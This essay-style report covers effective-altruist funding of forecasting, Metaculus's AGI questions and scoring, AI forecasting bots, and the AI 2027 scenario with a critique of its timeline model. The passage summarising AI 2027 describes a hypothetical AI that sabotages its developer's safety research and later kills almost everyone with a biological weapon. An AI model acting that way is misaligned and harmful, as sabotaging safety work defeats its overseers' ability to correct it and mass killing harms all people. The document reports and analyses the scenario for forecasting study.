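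Applications closed on 6 February 2026. On 25 February Coefficient Giving added a note to the call saying it was winding down the forecasting programme, by then called the Forecasting Fund. It would still assess the proposals but expected to fund fewer than it had announced. On 19 March another Coefficient Giving call, for courses, conferences and fellowships, still listed forecasting as a subject, according to CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a notice from a research centre at the University of Washington. The fund closed on 30 March.

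Neither the note nor the fund's closing statement gives a reason. In the statement, Coefficient Giving repeats the case for explicit probabilities and describes the fund's work in the past tense. It says it still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI.

Coefficient Giving ended its forecasting programme but kept funding some forecasting, and outsiders can only guess why. It may have come to doubt that forecasts were reaching decision-makers. It may also have seen no need for a separate fund once most of the forecasting it wanted concerned AI. The second explanation fits the grants' shift towards AI and the decision to move the remaining ones to the AI fund, but it doesn't rule out the first.

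Forecasting grants now face different competition. In the comments on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, an EA Forum post that appeared after the closure, one reader welcomed the change, assuming that staff would now judge forecasting grants by the same criteria as the other grants in each fund. Another said that FRI's work was really a branch of AI safety and should have to meet that field's higher standard. FRI's chief executive, Josh Rosenberg, largely accepted the comparison. He replied that most of FRI's funding had gone to forecasts about AI or to automating forecasting research. He argued that measuring AI's progress and risks deserves its own share of an AI budget, alongside technical safety research and governance.

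### Fifty million or a hundred

The post, *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, puts effective altruists' spending on forecasting at "near $100M". Its author was once the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold and had been criticising these grants for years. Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants totalled a little over $44 million as of November 2025. Even if Coefficient Giving had paid out the full $10 million from its last call, which it said it would not do, the total would be about $54 million.

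Much of the gap comes from what each figure covers. The author counts money from all effective altruists, including investments in Manifold, which Open Philanthropy did not make. Labels also matter, since Open Philanthropy filed the Hypermind contract under AI, and Tereick said in 2024 that most of its smaller forecasting projects had lacked the forecasting label until his team corrected the records. Another commenter guessed that $10 million a year of the money for AI and the long-term future might go to forecasting, but only if one counts groups such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and the AI 2027 scenario. Ten years at that rate would come to $100 million, although nobody was spending $10 million a year in 2016.

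The larger figure also includes a known error. According to the post, the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, had received millions of dollars, but somebody from the centre replied that it had not, and that most of its income came from clients. The author explained that he had added up totals from Open Philanthropy's spreadsheets, and promised a correction. He never published an itemised list, so $100 million is best read as a rough upper estimate of everything that might count as forecasting. About $50 million is a much better supported figure for Open Philanthropy's own forecasting programme.

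The spending was also very uneven. A commenter reported that the fund granted $15.9 million in 2025. If that figure includes all of FRI's February award, FRI received almost two thirds of the year's money.

### Other funders, and the groups that relied on them

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs who promise to give away part of their wealth, recommended Tetlock's work to its donors in 2020. With its funding, Tetlock, the economist Ezra Karger and others wrote a paper on improving judgments about existential risks, which sets out ten unsolved problems. One is how to reward honest estimates of whether a policy would reduce a risk, when nobody will see what would have happened without the policy. Founders Pledge's *Professor Philip Tetlock's forecasting research* notes that good tournament questions have clear rules for settling them and a base rate to start from, and that many questions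 about global catastrophes have neither. It gives the most likely result as "marginal progress, if any".

Founders Pledge's support for Tetlock was not independent of Open Philanthropy's, however. Founders Pledge says its first recommendation drew on Open Philanthropy's expertise and background research, and it discloses that Open Philanthropy had given it unrelated grants. Citing both funders as evidence of the work's promise would therefore partly count the same judgment twice.

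Founders Pledge has since moved towards funding institutions. Its most recent large forecasting grant started a forecasting practice at a think tank on international security. The employee who investigated the grant commented under the post that almost everyone interviewed saw accurate forecasts as a by-product. They valued having to write good questions and bring disagreements into the open. The employee also thought further research on precise calibration was probably not worth paying for, since no important institution would act differently on 63% than on 65%. Friedman and colleagues' finding that rounding forecasts to the nearest five percentage points loses very little accuracy is consistent with this view.

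The FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was briefly another source of money. In September 2022 the forecaster Nuño Sempere reported in his newsletter that it was offering more than $1 million in prizes to people who could change its views about AI. FTX went bankrupt that November.

The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) was one small group affected by this. Ozzie Gooen started it in 2019 to build software for researchers who work with uncertain quantities. Its tools include Guesstimate, a spreadsheet in which a cell can hold a range of values, and Squiggle, a programming language for calculating with such ranges. Its funders included Coefficient Giving and the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller EA fund that had also supported Tetlock's team. In 2026 QURI stopped developing new software and had no full-time staff left. Gooen took a job in AI safety at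 Google DeepMind.

The closure of the Forecasting Fund explains only part of this. Gooen said he had felt short of money for computing, worried that advanced AI might arrive soon, and thought he could do more good in the new job. He also found it hard to raise money, because most EA funders now focus on fields such as technical AI safety and biosecurity, and the two that had been interested in work like QURI's both closed quickly. The Long-Term Future Fund is also closing, and part of its remaining balance will go to a new fund for AI, according to *Closing the LTFF*. QURI has enough money to keep Guesstimate and Squiggle running for at least four years.

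## Metaculus and its forecasts of general AI

People who want a date for the arrival of general AI (AGI), roughly a machine that can do the full range of mental work people do, usually get it from Metaculus, one of the forecasting sites that Open Philanthropy supported. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin founded it in 2015, the year GJP's tournament ended. Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on the safety of powerful technologies, so the site was tied to the AI-risk community from the start. Metaculus now lists effective altruism and AI among its main subjects.

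Metaculus is more convenient to quote than other sources. AI Impacts publishes a new survey of researchers only every year or few years. Metaculus has had two questions about general AI open since 2020, and the median date for each changes as people revise their forecasts, so a journalist can quote a current one on any day.

### How the site turns opinions into a date

Any registered Metaculus user can propose a question. Moderators pick the ones they want and edit them until, ideally, two strangers would agree on the outcome. Each question has resolution criteria, rules that administrators later use to decide what happened. Metaculus compares these rules to a legal contract and follows their wording, even if the background text suggests a different outcome. If the wording doesn't cover what happened, the administrators annul the question and nobody gets a score.

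Forecasters on Metaculus give a probability for a yes-or-no question and spread their probability over a range of dates for a question about timing. They can revise their forecasts whenever they like. Metaculus combines everyone's latest forecasts into a "Community Prediction", a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. If three equally weighted forecasts are 80%, 60% and 20%, the median is 60%, and it would stay at 60% if the lowest forecast dropped to 1%.

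Metaculus scores forecasters with versions of the log score. The Baseline score on a yes-or-no question is 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 50% scores 0, and a forecast of 80% scores 68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't. The Peer score compares a forecaster with the other people on the same question. If an event happens after she said 80% and her only rival said 60%, she gets 100 × (ln 0.8 − ln 0.6), or 29 points, and he loses 29. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the site averages each score over the full period the question was scheduled to be open, so a good early forecast raises the score more than a good late one. Metaculus says it prefers log scores because it wants to forecast rare events with large consequences, for which GJP's Brier score is not sensitive enough.

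Metaculus resembles GJP in its strict question rules, numerical probabilities, frequent revision, proper scoring rule and pooled forecast that gives more weight to recent predictions. They differ most in who forecasts and how much forecasters' records count. GJP screened its volunteers, and many of them then received training or joined a team. Anyone can sign up to Metaculus, and the comments under each question are the closest equivalent to a team. Metaculus also pays a group of "Pro Forecasters" with strong records, but only for particular projects.

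Until November 2024, the site also published a "Metaculus Prediction", which gave more weight to people with good records and then extremized the result, much as GJP's best algorithm had done. On questions that closed in 2021, its Brier score was 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.108 for the Community Prediction, so most readers lost little when Metaculus dropped it. But the site no longer uses the part of GJP's method that did most for GJP's reputation. Metaculus still tells newcomers that Tetlock showed pooled forecasts could beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information. In Goldstein's study, however, the plain average of GJP's forecasts was less accurate than the analysts' prediction market, so Tetlock's result lends little support to a median that ignores track records.

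### Two definitions of general AI

The older of the two questions opened on 18 January 2020. Its author signs as Anthony, presumably Aguirre himself. He first called it a question about "Artificial General Intelligence", and the site now calls the same thing "weakly general AI". In the original text, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, he concedes that AGI is hard to define and that his version sets "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than another Metaculus question about machines matching people. A single system must be able to do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

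- pass a Turing test, in which judges chat with a machine and a person and try to tell them apart, of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to;
- match the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college-entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data;
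- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the controls alone, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified". It should be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem, for example, or describe its progress through the game, so a combination of four specialised programs would not qualify. Either a demonstration or a credible statement by the developers is enough. If there is a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it. The question resolves to the day somebody first described the system in public, even if the ruling comes much later.

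The other question, on the "first general AI system", opened in August 2020. People often call the pair the weak and strong AGI questions. To settle the strong one, a single unified system must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask hard questions and do their best to unmask it;
- control a robot that puts together a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions;
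- average at least 90% across a large set of exam-style questions in many subjects compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a benchmark of programming exercises, with its first answer.

Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces most of these rules and gives the median for March 2026. Metaculus displayed the other medians below on their respective dates.

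| Date of the forecast | Median, weakly general AI | Median, first general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | July 2032 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The medians had fallen much further before that. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the median forecast for weak AGI was around 2050 in early 2020, when about 20 people had answered. It was 2026 by the time 747 people had answered. At one point it was October 2025, a date that somebody copied into the question *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* on Manifold, a play-money prediction market.

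### Why the date moved later while AI improved

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast for weakly general AI moved 16 months later, even though AI kept improving. The writer Todd had forecast that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, would be 32% at the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasters expected (Todd 2026, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it was 94% by September 2026.

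Part of the delay comes from time passing without a qualifying system. In Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), forecasters in August 2025 gave a 25% chance to dates before 9 January 2026 and 25% to dates after 5 June 2030. No system had qualified when January 2026 came. A forecaster who learns only this should remove the expired part of her forecast and scale up the rest. If one interpolates between the published quartiles, a little over a third of the August probability had expired by 20 June 2026, and the median of the rest was in the first half of 2029. The actual median that day was June 2028. Forecasters had therefore moved their date later by less than the passage of time would justify, which means they had become more optimistic about the pace of AI even though their median moved later.

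The Atari game is the most likely reason nothing had qualified. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote in February 2026 that AI had reportedly met three of the four conditions: GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT. These are three different models, though a newer one could probably pass all three tests. The remaining condition was *Montezuma's Revenge*, which gives points so rarely that programs that learn by trial and error struggle to get started. Companies that sell office assistants also have little reason to train their models to play a game from 1984.

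Opinions about which condition is hardest have changed, however. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a LessWrong post from May 2023, picked the Turing test as the hardest because it is the only condition in which people try to make the machine fail.

A separate Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge*, is stricter, since the system must learn to play in under 30 minutes. In December 2024 the median forecast was July 2025. Eleven months later it had slipped by nine months, to April 2026. Only about 60 people had answered, but one would expect such a delay if the obstacle is a task that nobody is trying very hard to do.

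The Atari game can't be the only reason the forecasts moved later, because the strong question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), has no Atari condition and its median also moved, from July 2032 on 9 August 2025 to June 2033 on 30 October. The passing of time without such a system doesn't explain this shift either, since hardly anyone had expected one within those twelve weeks. Something else made forecasters more cautious about both questions that autumn, but the medians don't show what it was.

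The forecasts may also have shifted because different people were answering, but this is harder to check. The weak question had 1,674 forecasters at the end of August 2025 and about 1,800 in October 2026, so at most a hundred or two had joined. But the median gives more weight to recent forecasts, so a few dozen active people could move it while hundreds of others left their old answers in place. Newcomers probably mattered much more in the early years. The median fell from 2050 to 2026 as the number of forecasters grew from 20 to 747, which may reflect different people joining as well as changed minds.

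The trend then reversed, and in the three months to 26 October 2026 the weak median moved almost a year earlier and the strong median about two years earlier. Todd reports that in September an AI system seemed to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, although nobody had yet formally validated the result. A proof has no direct bearing on the questions' video game and model car requirements. Forecasters may think that a system this capable would learn the game quickly, or they may be answering a looser question about how impressive AI has become.

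On the same day, Metaculus's lower quartile for weakly general AI was 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. Some of these forecasts must be old ones that nobody has revised. But a forecaster can also sensibly put probability on past dates, because the rules date the event from the first public description of the system. The administrators could decide next year that a system from last summer qualified.

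The site's medians are also hard to reconcile. Forecasters expected 28.1 months between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. Counting from September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the "first general AI system". Adding medians is not strictly valid, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, against 1,900 for the one about the first general AI system. Still, if one of these dates is quoted as the view of "Metaculus", another Metaculus page may imply something different.

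### Accuracy on AI questions

Neither AGI question has been settled, so the best available evidence of the forecasts' accuracy is the site's record on AI questions that have been settled. In 2023 three Metaculus employees, Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred, published an analysis on the EA Forum in response to a claim that the site's forecasts on AI were "near chance". They counted 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 whose answer was a number or a date. They scored the latter with the continuous ranked probability score, which splits a forecast of, say, a benchmark result into many yes-or-no forecasts ("below 50?", "below 51?") and averages their Brier scores. A perfect score is 0 on both measures.

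| | Yes-or-no questions (Brier, 0 to 1) | Number and date questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Know-nothing forecast | 0.250 | 0.172 |

The critics' figure had been 0.237, from a smaller selection of the yes-or-no questions. Mühlbacher and colleagues argue that 0.207 is far from chance. A perfectly calibrated forecaster scores worse than that, on average, on any question whose probability lies between about 30% and 70%, and in their simulations a perfectly calibrated crowd would have scored worse on these 64 questions nearly a quarter of the time. This is a good answer to the charge that the forecasts are worthless, but it doesn't show that they are good. The crowd's score was 17% better than it would have got by always forecasting 50%, and about twice as bad as the 0.108 it got on all the questions that closed in 2021,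 perhaps because AI questions are harder.

The results for numbers and dates look better, but the comparison is easier, because a know-nothing forecast spreads its probability evenly over the whole allowed range, including values that nobody takes seriously. Metaculus, explaining its Baseline score, calls such a forecast "pretty easy to beat". A fairer test would compare the crowd's forecasts with an extension of the recent trend.

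Weighting people by their records and extremizing, methods effective altruists took from GJP, made the forecasts slightly worse on number and date questions. Mühlbacher told a reader that the crowd had been overconfident on the AI questions it did worst on, and that extremizing increased the overconfidence. Extremizing assumes that individual forecasters are too cautious, and on these questions they weren't. Another reader pointed out that Metaculus was evaluating its own forecasts and asked for the data. Mühlbacher directed him to the site's public interface and offered to share his code.

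He and his colleagues used questions about laws, company funding, chip exports and the popularity of research topics, as well as what AI could do. They caution that a good record on all of these wouldn't guarantee an accurate forecast on any particular AI question, and that it is still unsettled which questions should be used to judge such a record.

### Who quotes the dates

Press coverage repeats the forecast dates much more often than the criteria behind them. The Decoder did better than most, giving the history of the median forecast for weakly general AI and explaining why a two-hour adversarial Turing test is harder than the classic one. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033 from "nearly 2,000 contributors", but doesn't mention the model Ferrari or any of the other conditions, even though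 it has a section complaining that nobody agrees on what AGI means. It opens by saying that the "median expert estimate" has collapsed to 2033, but that figure comes from a website that anyone can join.

Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, summarises the strong question as a forecast of "when artificial general intelligence will be achieved" and recommends it as a guide to what the informed forecasting community thinks. The page gives the question's conditions only further down, where it reproduces the question. Two other articles on the site cite the page. Elsewhere, the site describes a more careful LessWrong post, which goes through the benchmarks one by one. The post finds AI closest on language and furthest behind on robotics and coding, and warns that a system could pass every benchmark and still be unable to replace a human worker.

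People repeat headline numbers without their qualifications, as happened with the claim that superforecasters beat the CIA by 30%. The omission matters more for AGI forecasts, because a reader who sees "AGI by 2030" may picture machines doing most jobs, while the forecasters were supposed to be predicting when AI would pass four tests.

### Objections and Metaculus' replies

Aguirre defends the criteria on the grounds that a question without them can't be settled. Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question. He chose tests that somebody could check, and the site later changed the name to "weakly general AI", which accurately describes what they measure. Some people doubt even the harder definition. In the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak*, which had only seven traders, the price implied a 76% chance that the market's creator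 would not feel comfortable calling the winning system AGI. Strict criteria may not match what people mean by general AI, and forecasters who don't read them may be predicting something else, though nobody knows how many forecasters that is.

Others object that Metaculus users can't bet more when they know more, so a person making things up counts as much as an expert. *Metaculus and medians* quotes this complaint and responds that giving each person one vote and taking the median also limits the damage cranks can do, whereas in a market a crank with money could keep raising the stakes. Metaculus adds that the Community Prediction beats most of the individuals behind it, but notes that this depends on their errors cancelling, "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way". People who forecast AI on a site with links to effective altruism may well share a bias, and taking the median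 of 1,900 of them would not remove it.

The most serious problem is that the AGI questions give almost no feedback. Both are due to close around 2200, and Metaculus averages scores over a question's scheduled life, counting the years after an early resolution as zero, so forecasters have almost nothing to gain. Suppose weakly general AI arrives on the median date, 3 September 2027. Someone who made the best possible forecast, worth 183 points, on the opening day and kept it throughout would be scored for 7.6 years out of 180 and get about 8 points. Someone who started with the same forecast in late October 2026 would get less than one point. The typical score on an ordinary number or date question is 14.

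The rule keeps forecasters honest. If only the years before the event counted, people could gain by first claiming that it was imminent and changing their answer later. But the rule also leaves forecasters little reason to put effort into the questions that the public reads most. Metaculus forecasters give a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI, a forecast that is as hard to score as any p(doom).

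Metaculus responds to the lack of feedback on these two questions by saying that forecasters build a record on the hundreds of shorter-term questions related to them. This assumes that skill on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones. Kokotajlo made the same assumption when he argued for copying the habits of GJP's best forecasters, and the evidence for it is no stronger in Metaculus's case.

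### AI systems as entrants

Bots now compete on Metaculus too, but by default the site leaves them out of the Community Prediction. The AGI dates therefore still come from human forecasters, although many of them use AI for research. Bots have their own contests, which Metaculus has run under the name FutureEval since February 2026, and they can also enter the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament open to everyone.

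Forecasting bots have improved quickly. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review by a Metaculus employee (Wilson 2026), ranked bots ahead of the general public, close to the Community Prediction and behind the site's Pro Forecasters. *FutureEval Spring Results* reported that the professionals won again in that spring's bot tournament, which included questions such as the average price of petrol in April. In the Spring 2026 Cup, an AI system from the start-up Preseen came third.

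On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang, a self-described polymath in Texas, built the winner. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, he beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. He told the reporter that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his AI. The questions were about the price of Brent crude, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak from a cruise ship and whether any American state or EU country would restrict data centres.

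This is weaker evidence than a win over GJP's superforecasters would be, because the people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the best in the world. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) calls such placings more like "exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests, even though its author, a forecaster who works with Preseen, has an interest in the bots. A match against a team of professionals is a harder test. In June 2026 Metaculus forecasters gave a 98% chance that an AI would win one before 2030.

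Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes the contest between people and AI on ordinary questions as more or less over, and considers how far the skill extends to other kinds, such as what would happen if a government adopted a particular policy. The Cup can't answer that. It also can't show who is good at forecasting the date of general AI, because its questions close within four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this.

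Developers can let a bot practise in a way humans can't, by repeatedly giving it only the information available on some past date and having it forecast what came next. A bot could go through years of elections and oil prices this way in an afternoon. The method doesn't work for the arrival of general AI, because there is no earlier case to practise on.

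## From the outside view to AI 2027: forecasters' credentials in AI timelines

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo was reading GJP's papers for AI Impacts to learn how to forecast AI. Six years later he was the lead author of AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI overtakes people at every kind of mental work. Almost a million people visited its website within weeks. Kokotajlo and his coauthors presented it as the work of people with good records at prediction, and some readers trusted it for that reason.

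### The step from geopolitics to AI

In 2019 Kokotajlo wanted to know how far AI Impacts should rely on the outside view, which means starting from how often similar things have happened before. His evidence came from GJP's finding about comparison cases and from Tetlock's earlier contest, which ran from 1987 to 2003. In that contest, simple extrapolations of past trends and a formal statistical model both beat all the human experts.

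Kokotajlo conceded that this research "does not directly tell us anything" about how predictable AI is or whether reference classes help predict it. But because people who did well on one kind of GJP question also did well on others, he thought AI Impacts should imitate their practices and use the outside view "far more than we would naturally be inclined".

The correlation doesn't fully support this argument. It is evidence that a person who forecasts elections well will probably forecast debt downgrades well, but not that a particular method keeps working when there are few similar cases to count. Tetlock's advice to forecasters begins with triage, which means not wasting time on questions so "cloudlike" that even elaborate models can't beat a chimpanzee throwing darts. GJP couldn't establish whether the arrival of general AI is one of those questions.

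Kokotajlo knew the main objection to the outside view, that each side in a dispute can insist on its own reference class. Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis". Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for the chance of something that has never happened, shows how much two forecasts can differ even when both take the outside view. After *n* years without success, the rule gives a chance of 10/(*n* + 11) that success will come within the next ten. Someone who counts from 1956, when researchers first set out to build AI, has 69 failed years by 2025 and gets 12.5%. Someone who counts from 2012, when neural networks began winning image-recognition contests, has 13 and gets 42%.

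Kokotajlo also warned against what he called storytelling, in which a forecaster imagines a detailed course of events, adjusts it until it seems plausible, and gives it a matching probability. People overestimate how likely vivid stories are, so the probabilities they give to rival stories can add up to more than 100%. This had nearly happened to Kokotajlo on Metaculus, where he was answering a series of questions about causes of human extinction and had to lower all his estimates to make room for the last few. Following Tetlock, he allowed stories a smaller role in countering other stories and giving more cautious forecasters ideas to weigh.

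### What "outside view" came to mean

Two years later, Kokotajlo thought the advice had gone wrong, and in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) he asked effective altruists to stop using the term. Somebody had told him that any attempt to understand the take-off of general AI must use the outside view, because nobody has ever seen one. He thought this was backwards, since the outside view would work much better if there had been many take-offs to count.

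From his memory of hundreds of conversations, he listed the methods people now called the outside view. Tetlock's research supports some of them much better than others:

| What people called the outside view | Example | Nearest evidence in Tetlock's research |
|---|---|---|
| Reference classes | Counting how often similar events happened | GJP taught it, and forecasts that used it were more accurate |
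| Extrapolating a trend | Dating general AI from the growth of the world economy | Simple extrapolations beat experts in the earlier contest |
| Combining several methods | Giving a persuasive model only 50% weight | GJP taught volunteers to average several estimates |
| Deferring to a crowd | Adopting the result of an expert survey | Pooled forecasts did well on questions that closed within about a year |
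| Correcting for bias | Adding years because AI enthusiasts tend to expect AI soon | GJP taught people to watch for common biases |
| Distrusting weird claims | "It sounds like science fiction" | None |
| A prior based on intuition | "That just seems very unlikely" | None |

Kokotajlo complained that the good reputation of reference-class forecasting had spread to other methods called the "outside view". He guessed that only about a fifth of uses of the term still involved a reference class. He also objected to a recipe he had followed himself, in which people collect some outside-view estimates, add an inside view if they feel expert enough, and weight everything by intuition. He wrote that Tetlock doesn't recommend this and that the tournament results don't support it.

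One reader replied that the distinction between inside and outside views had often helped him, and that misuse is a poor reason to abandon a word. Kokotajlo thought all the methods grouped under these terms were sometimes appropriate, but he wanted people to name the one they were using so that others could judge it. His list of things people called the *inside* view includes extrapolating a trend with an argument for why that trend is the one to follow, which fairly describes AI 2027, the forecast he helped publish in 2025.

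### A story by forecasters

AI 2027 appeared in April 2025. In Filan's podcast episode *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that he wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined in mid-2024, Romeo Dean forecast computing power and security, and Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

In the story, AI has made progress in AI software 50% faster by early 2026, and it nearly automates all programming in early 2027. China steals the leading American company's model, which tightens the race between the two countries. AI systems then improve themselves, and within about a year they are far better than the best people at every mental task. When the company finds signs that its AI is sabotaging safety research, a committee votes on whether to slow down. If the company doesn't slow down, the AI kills almost everyone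 with a biological weapon in 2030. If it does, it spends a few months switching to a safer design, which happens to work. Lifland says the team tried for some time to write a happy ending that relied less on luck but couldn't make the politics realistic.

This is storytelling of the kind Kokotajlo had warned about, and the team was aware of the problem. Lifland says that each detail makes a story less likely to be true, and that the team put only perhaps 10 or 20% on the particular goals it gave its AI. Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when the writing began, but it had moved later by publication. The title doesn't convey that most of the team regarded 2027 as about the single most likely year, not as the median. If somebody gives 15% to 2027 and a little less to each year after it, 2027 is the most likely year, but a later date is still much more probable.

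On the scenario's website, the authors describe Kokotajlo as a former OpenAI researcher whose earlier predictions about AI have held up well. They describe Lifland as first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, formerly the INFER platform, which Open Philanthropy had funded. They say that Kokotajlo got many things wrong in a scenario he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, but foresaw models that reason step by step, American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million.

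Lifland's ranking, like a superforecaster's, is based on scored probabilities for questions that other people wrote, but few of those questions resemble the arrival of superhuman AI. Kokotajlo's scenario was about the right subject, and its successes are impressive. But a list of successes compiled afterwards doesn't show how many equally specific claims failed, so it can't be compared with a score.

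### How the model reaches a date

AI 2027 has five supporting research supplements, including a timelines forecast with its own computer code. Lifland says a separate supplement, on how fast AI would improve once it had automated programming, influenced the spacing of some milestones, but that otherwise both forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning. Moving the whole story by a year or two would have taken too much work. The year came from Kokotajlo's earlier judgment, in 2024, that AI mainly lacked the ability to carry out long tasks and that companies had barely begun training for it.

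The forecast contained almost no equations, so the clearest account of its mathematics is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), in which a pseudonymous computational physicist reconstructed the formulas from the code. The forecast's target is a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task a leading AI company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

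The simpler of the two methods extends a trend measured by the research group METR, which times people on programming tasks and checks which tasks AI can complete. An AI's "time horizon" is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. At a success rate of 80%, the longest horizon in early 2025 was 15 minutes, and the method starts with an assumed doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough.

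Lifland gave a 45% chance that every later doubling would take equally long, and 45% that each would take 10% less time than the one before. (The remaining 10% was for slowing growth.) If the first doubling takes *T* months and each one takes a fraction *d* of the time of the previous one, then *n* doublings take *T* × (1 − *dⁿ*)/(1 − *d*) months. Counting a working year as 2,000 hours, the two thresholds give:

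| | Jurkovic's threshold, 1.5 months | Lifland's threshold, 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed from 15 minutes | 10 | 16.3 |
| Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 months | 73 months |
| Time if each doubling takes 10% less than the last | 29 months | 37 months |

The model then adds a few months for the AI to become fast and cheap, and shortens the total because AI speeds up AI research. Lifland's median estimate was that algorithms were improving 1.1 times as fast as they would without AI's help, and that this would rise to 8.5 times when a superhuman coder existed. Because of this speedup, even the "exponential" version of the model grows faster than exponentially.

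The forecasters' thresholds for a superhuman coder differ by a factor of 80. If every doubling takes the same time, this difference moves the date by more than two years, but if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it moves the date by only about eight months. The date therefore depends much more on the assumed shape of the curve than on the assumed threshold.

### A curve that reaches infinity

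titotal's main objection was to the accelerating curve. However many doublings it includes, the total time can never exceed *T*/(1 − *d*), which is 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. At that point the horizon becomes infinite. As titotal put it, one could start with a horizon of a nanosecond, require a trillion years, and still get a superhuman coder before the end of 2029.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argued that if AI's time horizon were still a nanosecond, the first doubling ought to be much slower too, because the length of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. The response is right that changing only the starting point misrepresents the project's view. But it also confirms that, once the horizon is growing this way, the date depends almost entirely on the present doubling time and the 10% figure, which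 the original model treated as exact.

Both sides also argued about whether the horizon should accelerate at all. AI 2027 argued that it should, because an AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If such an AI ever exists, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. METR's researchers had made the same argument. AI 2027 also argued that a 2,000-year task needs few skills that a 1,000-year task doesn't, and that these are mainly planning and noticing one's own mistakes, whereas a two-minute task may need knowledge that a one-minute task doesn't.

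titotal thought the idea of an infinite horizon made little sense, since it would mean tasks that take a person forever. The authors replied that they measure AI against people. An infinite horizon in their sense means that the AI can do whatever people can do, however long it takes them. This settles part of the disagreement, but titotal had a better objection in the comments. With the model's typical values, the horizon grows from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks. In so short a time no company could add much computing power, data or staff, and the model already counts help from AI researchers separately. The authors' argument about shared skills gives a reason to expect some acceleration, but doesn't explain why it should be this abrupt.

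The data don't show which curve is right. titotal fitted the accelerating curve and a milder one of his own to METR's 11 points, and both fitted about equally well. By 2030, the first gives an infinite time horizon and the second gives one of a few months. He then drew six curves, each with plausible arguments for it, on which a superhuman coder arrives as early as 2026, as late as 2035, or never. The AI 2027 team liked this part of his analysis enough to say it would have been at home on their own blog, but they still thought forecasters should use their judgment where the data run out.

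### What the authors conceded

Some of titotal's points were about plain mistakes. When run backwards, the model implied that AI research in 2025 was about two thirds faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools sped it up by only 3 to 30%. The authors traced this to a bug in how the code filled in the speed-up between the present and the arrival of a superhuman coder.

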